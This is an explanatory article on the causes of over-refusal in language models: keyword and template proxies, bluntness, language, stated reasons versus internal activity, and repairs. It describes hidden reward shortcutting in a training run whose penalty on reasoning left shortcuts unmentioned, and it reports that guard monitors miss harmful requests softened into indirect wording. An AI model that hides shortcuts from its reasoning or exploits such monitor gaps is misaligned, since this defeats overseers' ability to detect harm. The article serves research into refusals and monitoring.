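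For every keyword, the model trained to refuse that word answered the fewest questions. If the choice of keyword made no difference, each of the five models would be equally likely to come last for a given word, and this pattern would occur about once in 3,125 tries. The individual effects are less certain, because a gap of six points is only three questions and most of the drop for "money" occurred whichever keyword the researchers chose.

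A fixed opening phrase can reduce how many safe prompts a model answers, even if the phrase isn't a refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the model answered 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% without the phrase and 39% with stock refusals. The phrase appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so the model may have learned it as the start of a warning. If so, any fixed opening could become linked to surface features of those requests.

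The researchers also inspected attribution scores by hand for 79 safe XSTest prompts. In the model trained with stock refusals, the scores emphasised risky words in 48 prompts and uninformative words in 24. In the model trained without stock refusals, they emphasised meaningful parts of the request in 78 prompts. People decided what counted as meaningful, so these figures partly measure how plausible the scores seem to people. The difference between the models is still notable because their training data differed only in the stock refusals.

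### The same words with a different purpose

*DeShortcut-Align* tested whether a model's refusals change when a request's purpose changes but its sensitive words stay. In 150 harmful prompts, the researchers identified the words with the highest Token Sensitivity Scores, which measure how much masking a word changes the likelihood of a refusal. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request around the same words. The tested model was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for safety with reinforcement learning.

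It avoided giving harmful help on 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but also failed to help properly with 94.67% of the harmless ones. The two rates are close partly because they use different definitions. Any reply that doesn't comply with a harmful request counts as a success, while anything short of full help on a harmless prompt counts as a false refusal, including an answer with unnecessary warnings. A cautious partial answer could raise both rates.

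The pairs also cover only two of the design's four cells, because they don't include harmless requests on the same subjects without the sensitive words. This model refused 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 94% of those in FalseReject, so it may have been reacting to sensitive subjects in general. It solved 91.8% of a set of maths problems, so it wasn't refusing everything. The result is good evidence that the refusals depended little on the purpose of the request, but weaker evidence that particular words caused them.

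### Harmless phrases from refused requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A training example about fraudulent advertising might include "Can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the example may come to associate those phrases with refusal too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

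To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part from each of about 250 training requests and keep as much of the rest as possible. They also checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained. GPT-4o then rewrote each remainder at three levels, each further from the original wording. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for two models before and after training that weighted refusals at 20% and helpful answers at 80%.

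| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the training request | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Moderately reworded | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Heavily reworded | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused before training. Training raised its refusal rate by 68 points for the remainders but only 43 for the heavily reworded requests. For Llama 2, the increases were 45 and 29 points. Both models' increases were much larger for requests more similar to the training requests, which suggests that training didn't simply make the models refuse more of everything.

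But heavy rewording also makes a request shorter and vaguer, which could affect refusals for other reasons. Llama 2's refusal rate fell with rewording even before the new training. The experiment also treats each remainder as a whole, so it can't show whether the model reacted to the topic, the requested action or the polite opening. Swapping one phrase at a time would separate their effects.

Some of the paper's most dramatic figures are less informative, because they may reflect a tendency to refuse almost anything. After training on refusals alone, the Llama 3 model refused 100% of the remainders. But in another of the paper's experiments, the same model refused 95.75% of a set of maths word problems after fine-tuning on refusals and general instructions.

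Xue and colleagues also looked at ordinary questions that they hadn't built from the training data. In Llama 2's internal activity after training, the questions it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the questions it answered were. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

### The chat template

The chat template is one of the clearest proxies because it carries no information about whether a request is harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* tested harmful requests with and without the template and measured the defence rate, the share of requests for which the model gave no harmful help. The table shows how many percentage points the rate fell without the template, averaged over three test sets.

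| Model | Before the researchers' safety training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

Safety training clearly increased the two DeepSeek models' dependence on the template. On one test set, the fine-tuned 7B model's defence rate fell from 99% to 78% without the template. Qwen3-4B already depended on the template, perhaps because of its developer's earlier training, and the new training made little difference. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest increase, from 6.3 points to an average of 23.8 over three training runs.

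Smaller gaps may be unreliable because Llama Guard judged the replies, and it agreed with human experts on only 77% of 150 replies from a model without the new safety training. The full template also includes instructions to reason before answering, so removing it changes the task as well as the formatting. People using a hosted chatbot usually can't remove the template, because the provider adds it, so the weakness matters more for models that people run themselves.

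The researchers also tracked how these dependencies developed during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 training steps, the model's reward rose quickly, false refusals increased and the template gap widened. From step 40 to step 100, the template gap narrowed but false refusals kept rising. The researchers interpret this as the model relying less on the template and more on alarming words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and the model was learning little.

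The last phase follows from how the training method works. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples several replies to a prompt and compares their rewards. Reply $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward for the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all four replies to a harmful request are refusals with full reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing more. This happens whether the model refused because of the harm or because of the template. Harmless prompts that share the template or the alarming words would still produce a useful signal, because refusing them would lower the reward.

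The explanation for the middle phase is less certain. A growing dependence on alarming words would increase false refusals, but so would a general rise in caution. Running keyword swaps on saved copies of the model from steps 40 and 100 would help tell these explanations apart.

### Background sentences

A request often combines background with a question, and either can sound dangerous. Wu and colleagues built 600 requests to separate the two, covering subjects such as finance and biotechnology. In each, one sentence gave a calm or alarming background, and another asked a question whose answer would be harmless or harmful. They tested 12 open models and focused mainly on the requests in which the two parts conflicted.

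The table shows how often some of the models refused those conflicting requests, in percent.

| Model | Harmful question, calm background | Harmless question, alarming background |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 80 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 82 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 16 | 9 |

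All 12 models refused harmful questions with harmless backgrounds more often than harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. A model that looked only at the background would do the reverse, so the question had more influence overall than the background, unless the harmful questions also contained alarming words. That is less likely because the researchers tried to keep the questions' wording neutral. The paper concludes that models rely too heavily on the background and take little account of consequences. The models did refuse many harmless questions with alarming backgrounds, so the background, or something else about those requests, often misled them.

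Attribution and direct tests gave different impressions of whether Qwen2.5-7B's refusals depend more on the question or the background. Wu and colleagues used gradients to score both parts of the input for the first six tokens of the model's replies. The question didn't score clearly higher than the background, and some of the scores were negative. Wu and colleagues present these scores as heatmaps, without summary numbers. In direct tests, the model refused 39% of harmful questions with calm backgrounds and 26% of harmless questions with alarming ones. The direct tests are better evidence because they compare actual refusals on requests the researchers designed for the purpose.

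### Instruction words and the first word of the reply

In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to examine why a reasoning model begins its reply with "Okay" instead of "Sorry". In their example of a harmful request, most of the credit went to structural words and words giving the instruction. This could mean the model was attending to the task and overlooking the danger. But one request isn't enough to establish a pattern, and these models usually begin with "Okay" even when they go on to refuse. The scores may explain why the model starts reasoning and have little to do with whether it eventually refuses.

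The first word of the reasoning can still influence that decision. When the researchers made this word "Safety", the share of harmful requests that received unsafe replies fell from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter one. A refusal can therefore depend partly on a word in the model's reasoning, which an analysis that scores only the user's words would miss.

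### Language

The same request can get a different response in another language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million replies to 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. They tested 16 commercial models under several sampling settings, 61 configurations in total.

Earlier research had found that safety training works less well in languages with little training data. That was true of GPT models, which often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, although they weren't all the same ones.

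Differences between languages might come from the model, the language or a poor translation. To separate these, the researchers used a model equivalent to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = k\,(S - D),$$

where $S$ is how safe the model is in the language and $D$ is how difficult the prompt is in that language. $S$ consists of the model's general safety and an adjustment for the language. $D$ is the sum of the prompt's difficulty in English, the extra difficulty of the language, and a remainder peculiar to this prompt in this language. The multiplier $k$ measures how well the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

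Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this remainder, although a few severe mistranslations caused large outliers. Native speakers also found prompts whose meaning depended on culture even when the translation was good. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed a failure to understand the prompt, so confusion wasn't the main reason for its better results outside English.

Language affects refusals, but the direction of the effect depends on the model. The study doesn't show how language affects false refusals, because all its prompts were harmful. A model that refuses more harmful requests in Bengali might be better at recognising harm in Bengali, or it might refuse more requests of every kind. Sending harmless prompts in the same languages would distinguish these two explanations.

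### Bluntness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much refusals and harm flags depend on how directly a request is worded when its purpose stays the same. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and gave each an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. One version kept the original wording, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that the versions had the same purpose and were correctly ordered by directness. Human annotators confirmed this on a sample, though they were less consistent at telling direct from blunt.

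Karne drew eight replies to each version from the main model, Gemma-4-31B, and counted a request as answered if at least one complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones, so bluntness made a large difference to whether it refused. The main results also held for Qwen3-32B.

Karne then gave the same requests to four guard models that read only the prompt. To make the guards comparable, Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The table shows the percentage of the 647 harmful requests that each guard flagged.

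| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 74 | 76 |

When requests were phrased more mildly, Gemma answered more of them and the guards missed more of them. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a milder form. Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of these in a form that Gemma answered, and even the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153. Three monitors based on Gemma's internal activity each missed between 259 and 270.

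Allowing more false alarms didn't remove the pattern. When Karne let each guard flag 10% of harmless prompts, the guards' catch rate was still 1.7 times as high, on average, for requests that Gemma refused as for requests it answered. Combining monitors didn't help much either. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request whenever either monitor did, and with the total false alarm rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. The monitors tended to miss the same requests.

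### Whether a milder wording is a milder request

Karne argues that the model was wrong to answer the softened requests, and the guard wrong not to flag them, because the answers were still harmful. Two automated graders judged Gemma's replies against the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Human annotators largely agreed.

This reply is strong if the policy is about harmful content, because a guard meant to block dangerous information should also flag indirect questions that can elicit it. The reply is less convincing if the policy is about intent. People with innocent reasons are probably more likely to ask an indirect question than a blunt one, so the indirect version is weaker evidence of bad intent, and a somewhat lower score could be reasonable. To decide how far the score should fall, the guard's developer would need to know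 how often ordinary users send similar questions.

The 86% figure covers only requests that changed from refused to answered. It shows that the mildness of the softened requests can't explain most of the cases that matter in practice, in which the guard flagged nothing and the model gave a harmful answer. Some softened versions may still have been less harmful than the originals.

### Changing bluntness inside a guard

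Rewriting a sentence always changes more than its bluntness, so Karne also changed a guard's internal activity while leaving the text alone. The study recorded Qwen3Guard's activity on the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests and calculated the average difference. It then added some or all of that difference to Qwen3Guard's activity while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of these requests.

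The table gives the percentage flagged after the change. A step of 1 is as large as the average difference between indirect and blunt versions.

| Size of the step | Bluntness | Bluntness, harm direction removed | Bluntness learned from harmless requests | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

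The random change was the same size as the others and had almost no effect, so disturbing the guard wasn't enough to cause flags. The fourth column is the more important control. The first difference could contain information about harm as well as style, because a blunt harmful request may state the harm more clearly. The difference in the fourth column came from 450 harmless requests in indirect and blunt versions, and adding it still led the guard to flag nearly every request.

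This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard's verdict depends on something closely related to bluntness, but it doesn't show that the guard has a separate internal measure of bluntness. In the third column, Karne removed one direction the study had identified with harm, but information about harm could remain elsewhere in the guard's activity. The test also covers only one guard and one way of changing it. Adding the same difference to harmless requests would show whether bluntness can trigger a flag by itself or only makes the guard more likely to flag requests that already show signs of harm.

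### How much harm itself matters

Results on harmless requests suggest that blunt wording alone doesn't trigger a flag. At the same threshold, the unmodified Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless requests in their original wording and 0.6% after they were reworded to be more indirect. It flagged 40% of the indirect harmful requests, so it distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well even when both were indirect, although the two groups also differed in subject. Many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts contain an alarming word, yet it flagged only one (0.4%). XSTest may have been in Qwen3Guard's training data, but even so, the guard is unlikely to flag every prompt that contains an alarming word.

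Models may also recognise harm without acting on it. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity, using only requests whose background and question were both risky or both safe, then tested it on requests where only one was risky. In the model's middle layers, the probe identified the harmful questions almost perfectly, which it couldn't have done if the activity had reflected only the background. A probe can show that this information was available, but not that the model used it when deciding whether to refuse.

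These results may not apply to newer or larger models. The OverKill study tested models from 2023. The experiments on keywords, leftover phrases and templates used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, most of which the researchers had fine-tuned. Those experiments show that safety training can create a dependence on a proxy, but a company with more varied training data may avoid it. The commercial models in Jordan's tests rarely refused XSTest's safe prompts.

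The bluntness results and the language study are more relevant to current systems, since Gemma 4 is a 2026 model and the language study tested commercial models. Both used mainly harmful requests, so they are better evidence about missed harm than about false refusals. The models Jordan tested still refused many of FalseReject's harmless prompts, so false refusals haven't disappeared. Testing matched versions of those prompts would be a good way to find out why.

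## Comparing the result with the model's stated reasons and internal activity

Neither a model's stated reasons for refusing nor its internal activity can replace a test that changes a cue in the input. Both can suggest cues to test. Internal activity, which an analyst can examine with access to the model's weights, can also help explain how a cue leads to a refusal.

### The reasons models give

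Many refusals don't include a reason specific enough to test. For example, a reply that calls a request harmful doesn't show which part of the request mattered. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the refusals they collected cited ethics, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited the model's inability to help. The other 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time, while 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason.

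A follow-up question may produce a more specific answer, but the model writes that answer after refusing, so the answer can't have influenced the refusal. Reasoning written before the reply can influence it but may leave out a cue that affected the reply, as in the experiments with hints.

### Changing the stated reason

Suppose a model refuses the request about the Christmas lights and explains that strangling could injure a person. If that is why it refused, making clear that nobody could get hurt should make a refusal less likely. The analyst can test this prediction, and also change a cue that the explanation doesn't mention. The results might look like this:

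| Version of the request | Refusals in 20 replies |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Adds "Nobody is near the lights" | 17 |
| Adds "The lights are in the garage" | 18 |
| Replaces "strangle" with "sort out" | 1 |

The third version checks whether adding any sentence changes the refusal rate. In this example, the refusal depends on the verb and hardly at all on the stated danger. The model's explanation may still be partly right, because the model might have taken "strangle" as a sign of danger to a person and ignored the added sentence. In that case, the word would have led the model to infer danger, and the inferred danger would have led it to refuse.

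In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) turned this kind of test into a general method. A second language model rewrites a question to change one concept at a time, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. Matton then compares these effects with the concepts that the model's explanations imply were important. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. An analyst therefore needs to test both the factors an explanation mentions and those it might have left out.

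Explanations are still a good source of hypotheses. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, seeing a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model being explained. However, for the best models, the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary by task and model, so a good result on one task may not carry over to refusals.

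One simple control is to show the refused request to a different model and ask why the first model might have refused. If both give the same reason, the first model's explanation may be only a sensible guess based on the text of the request.

### Explanations from guard models

Some newer guard models write their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that researchers still judge these guards mainly by whether the verdict is correct. It argues that the reasoning should follow the safety policy and the verdict should follow from the reasoning. An analyst can check both by reading the output. If a guard writes that a request poses no risk and then flags it, the reasoning doesn't explain the flag.

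A guard could pass these checks even if it reacted to the word "strangle" and then wrote reasoning to fit. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) raises the possibility that a guard's reasoning only justifies a verdict it would have reached anyway. The paper also finds that, at a strict limit on false alarms, a small guard that outputs only a label catches far more harmful text than a reasoning guard. So a written explanation doesn't show that the verdict is more reliable.

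*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested explanations from language models that judge summaries. The researchers changed labels attached to the material, and the judges often responded with rationalisations. The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals, but the same test would suit a guard. An analyst could attach a label such as "reported by users" to a harmless request, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

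### How training can hide a reason

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

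The 61% figure measures how often shortcut-related terms appeared in the reasoning, according to a passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model.

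Something similar could happen with refusals. If a developer penalised reasoning that cites an alarming word as the reason for refusing, the model might stop mentioning the word but keep refusing because of it. An analyst should therefore find out whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, although even the developer may not know at first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This is a reason not to treat a cue's absence from the reasoning as evidence that it had no effect, though it doesn't show that those models' reasoning became misleading.

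### Directions in a model's activity

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If two kinds of prompt tend to produce activations in different parts of this space, the line from one average to the other is a direction. For harmful and harmless prompts, the direction is

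$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert},$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average activation and dividing by the length of the difference gives $\hat{r}$ a length of one. The projection $h \cdot \hat{r}$ measures how far a prompt's activation lies along the direction.

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging $(3, 5)$ for harmful prompts and $(0, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average has a projection of 5.8 on this direction, and the harmless average has one of 0.8. A new prompt at $(2, 3)$ has a projection of 3.6, slightly closer to that of the harmful average.

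*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction of this kind, now known as the refusal direction, that strongly influences refusal in open chat models. Adding it to a model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests.

A direction can also pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, calculates a refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts in one dataset and 450 harmless prompts in another. The two sets probably differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harm. If the word "strangle" moves a request along such a direction, the cause could be perceived harm, a tendency to refuse or just alarming vocabulary.

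### Harmfulness and refusal

When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal always occur together, so researchers can't tell from these requests which of the two a direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore also studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which is the end of the chat template's closing markers.

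When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its internal activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for other harmless requests, but by the end of the template it resembled its activity for refused harmful requests. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the opposite pattern. So a model may refuse a request even though its earlier activity resembles its activity for harmless ones.

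Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, given these patterns, the model might still be judging harm at the end of the template, but wrongly. To test this, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. To label a request harmful, the model now had to answer with an agreeable word instead of a typical refusal word.

Moving a harmless request's internal activity along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions differ. It is weaker evidence that moving along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because doing so might make the model more likely to say "No" whatever its judgement.

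Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked at individual kinds of harm. They wrote 100 matched pairs for each of 11 risk categories. One pair asked for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They calculated a harm direction $v_c$ for each category, then removed the part it shared with a general harm direction $\hat{v}_g$:

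$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g.$$

They added the remainder, $\tilde{v}_c$, to the model's activity on harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

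Those two categories are unusual, though. In each of the three models tested, the categories that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Some matched pairs, such as a post "mocking" an ethnic group and one "celebrating" it, differ in tone and alarming words as well as in harm, so the resulting directions may partly reflect those surface cues.

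For the request about the lights, these findings suggest measuring the harmfulness and refusal projections with "strangle" and again with "sort out". If "strangle" raises both, the model may have misjudged the request as harmful. If it raises only the refusal projection, the word may trigger refusal without making the request seem harmful. The analyst should calculate the directions from prompts that vary harmful purpose and alarming words separately, as in the four-cell design.

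### Tracing a word to a refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looks for the concepts that move a model towards refusing. The researchers studied Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder to divide its activity into features. They measured the projection onto the refusal direction, $m$, at layer 15, then computed how sensitive it was to activity at layer 5. Each feature $i$ got the score

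$$g_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_t} m,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. A high score means that adding the feature should push the model towards refusal.

For the request "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model answers, the highest-scoring features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features for greetings and social gestures had strongly negative scores. Adding the sexual-content feature made the model refuse and mention sexually explicit material. On a question about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a scam feature made the model refuse to help scam people. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal projection.

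A high score doesn't mean that a feature was active in the original prompt, only that it *would* encourage refusal if it were. To link a word to a refusal, the analyst also needs the feature's activity on that word, $z_{i,t}$:

$$a_{i,t} = z_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_t} m).$$

If a violence feature has activity 4 on "strangle" and a sensitivity of 0.5, it contributes about 2 to the refusal projection. A decoration feature with activity 3 on "lights" and a sensitivity of −0.2 contributes −0.6. The analyst can then replace "strangle" and check whether the violence feature's activity and the refusal rate both fall.

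The researchers used only three handwritten prompts and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They suspect that saturation makes gradients less informative when a model already refuses. Starting with a similar request that the model answers, such as one about "wrestling" the lights, might work better.

The same experiments show that a model can give a reason that didn't cause its refusal. When the researchers added the refusal direction itself to the question about payment, the model refused and warned about manipulation and fraud, but it also called charging for a service a legitimate business practice. The added direction caused the refusal, so the model probably wrote the warning to justify it.

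Attention can also suggest the wrong explanation for a refusal. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about killing a background process, with ordinary safe and unsafe requests. In most layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the last input token attended less to the target noun, such as "process", in the dangerous-sounding requests than in the others. Strengthening attention to the nouns didn't effectively reduce false refusals, which is evidence against the idea that the model refuses because it overlooks the noun. They suspect instead that a few attention heads link the harmless noun to refusal.

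### Redundancy and misleading neuron rankings

A model's internal features can substitute for one another, just as words in the input can. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found features that affect refusal but stay inactive unless other features are suppressed. Finding no effect from one feature therefore doesn't show that it plays no part in refusal.

A ranking of internal components can also be consistent but wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by several methods, counting each row of a weight matrix as a neuron. Ranking by average activity gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (correlation 0.994). For Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 0.965.

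The researchers then switched off the 30% of neurons that each method ranked least important. The model's perplexity (lower is better) rose to 139,874 with the activity ranking but only 97.8 with Integrated Gradients. The activity ranking was more stable, but it had marked many essential neurons as unimportant.

A further experiment tested whether rankings based on harmful and harmless prompts could identify neurons that affect refusal. Switching off a chosen 2% of neurons made the model refuse 92.6% of harmful requests about crime. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer produced an average refusal rate of 26.4%, so the effect depended on more than which layers the neurons were in.

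However, edits like this one also raised the refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The selected neurons may therefore respond partly to whether a request looks dangerous, even when it is harmless.

Two attribution methods each selected neurons that could be edited to produce refusals, although both methods chose only 3% to 6% of all the selected neurons. Two methods can therefore highlight different neurons without either being wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that the unedited model's refusals depended on either set. Eswar and colleagues claim that their selected neurons are sufficient to produce refusals, not that they are necessary. The SHAP study on GPT-2 showed that attribution scores for internal features need the same caution.

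### When the evidence agrees or disagrees

If replacing "strangle" changes the model's decision and its stated reason is also "strangle", the explanation adds little, because almost anyone would suspect that word. The explanation adds more if it correctly predicts the results of new tests, such as a refusal of "throttle" but not "wrestle". The model's internal activity can support the input test by showing how the word leads to a refusal. It can also suggest other words to test by showing which ones activate the same internal feature.

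When the sources disagree, the kind of disagreement suggests what to test next.

| Disagreement | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model blames a harmful purpose, but only changing the word affects the decision | The word made the purpose seem harmful, or the model wrote the reason to fit the refusal | Compare the harmfulness projections with and without the word |
| The reasoning never mentions the word, but changing it affects the decision | The reasoning left out a real influence | Repeat the swap in new requests |
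| The word activates a feature linked to refusal, but changing the word has no effect | Another cue is enough by itself, or the model doesn't use the feature here | Change all the related cues together |
| Changing the word affects the decision, but no internal feature stands out | The analyst examined the wrong layer, or several features share the effect | Examine other layers and groups of features |

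The input test should normally settle whether the decision relies on the cue, because it measures the decision directly. But the matched prompts may be faulty. For instance, if the model's stated reason is that "strangling" lights sounded like a coded request, the analyst may have changed how strange the sentence sounded as well as the verb. The "serenade" version would test that explanation.

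## Checking again after a repair

A repair also tests the diagnosis behind it. If the word "strangle" was causing false refusals, weakening its influence should make the model answer the request about the Christmas lights. The model should still refuse the request about the person, because its purpose is harmful. If it starts answering both, the model may have been relying on the word to recognize the harmful request, or the repair may have made it less cautious in general.

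Matched prompts can distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a model refuses too many harmless requests that contain alarming words and fails to refuse many harmful requests that don't. The table shows its refusal rates, in percent, before and after three hypothetical repairs.

| | Harmful, alarming word | Harmful, ordinary word | Harmless, alarming word | Harmless, ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
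| Before the repair | 95 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| The model ignores the word | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| The model recognises the purpose better | 95 | 95 | 3 | 3 |
| The model is less cautious about everything | 83 | 27 | 14 | 1 |

In the last row, the odds of refusal fall to a quarter of their earlier value in every cell. Ignoring the word removes the false refusals but also lowers the rate of correct refusals by 35 points, because the model was relying on the word for those too. If every test prompt contains an alarming word, the analyst can't tell whether the model is ignoring the word or has become less cautious in general, because either change reduces refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

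### Weakening the flagged words

Yuan and colleagues used SHAP to find the words that seemed to trigger refusals in four Llama models, then tried three fixes that need no retraining: telling the model to ignore the flagged words, having a language model rephrase the request, and attention steering, which reduced the model's attention to those words and was combined with mild suppression of some output scores.

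The table shows how many percentage points each fix added to compliance with XSB's safe prompts and, after the slash, its unsafe prompts.

| Model | Attention steering | Instruction to ignore the word | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8 / 11.0 | 1.4 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 4.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.6 / 15.5 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 10.7 / 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2 / 13.5 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 8.4 / 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 / 3.0 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 7.1 / 1.5 |

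Every fix raised every model's compliance on both safe and unsafe prompts. With attention steering, Llama 2 13B's compliance rose from 86.8% to 96.4% on safe prompts and from 28.5% to 44.0% on unsafe ones. The model answered about 33 more safe prompts and 37 more unsafe ones.

The most likely explanation is that the flagged words, like "strangle", supported correct refusals as well as false ones, so weakening them everywhere reduces both. However, XSB has no matching prompts with ordinary words, so a general loss of caution could produce similar results. Yuan and colleagues also report no control that weakens randomly chosen words. If steering reduces refusals whichever words it targets, we can't infer much from the result about SHAP's choice of words.

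Rephrasing did better than steering on both sides for all four models, which makes it the more useful repair. But it is a less informative test of what the model was responding to, because a rephrased request may also differ from the original in tone, grammar and strangeness.

### What training examples keep the same

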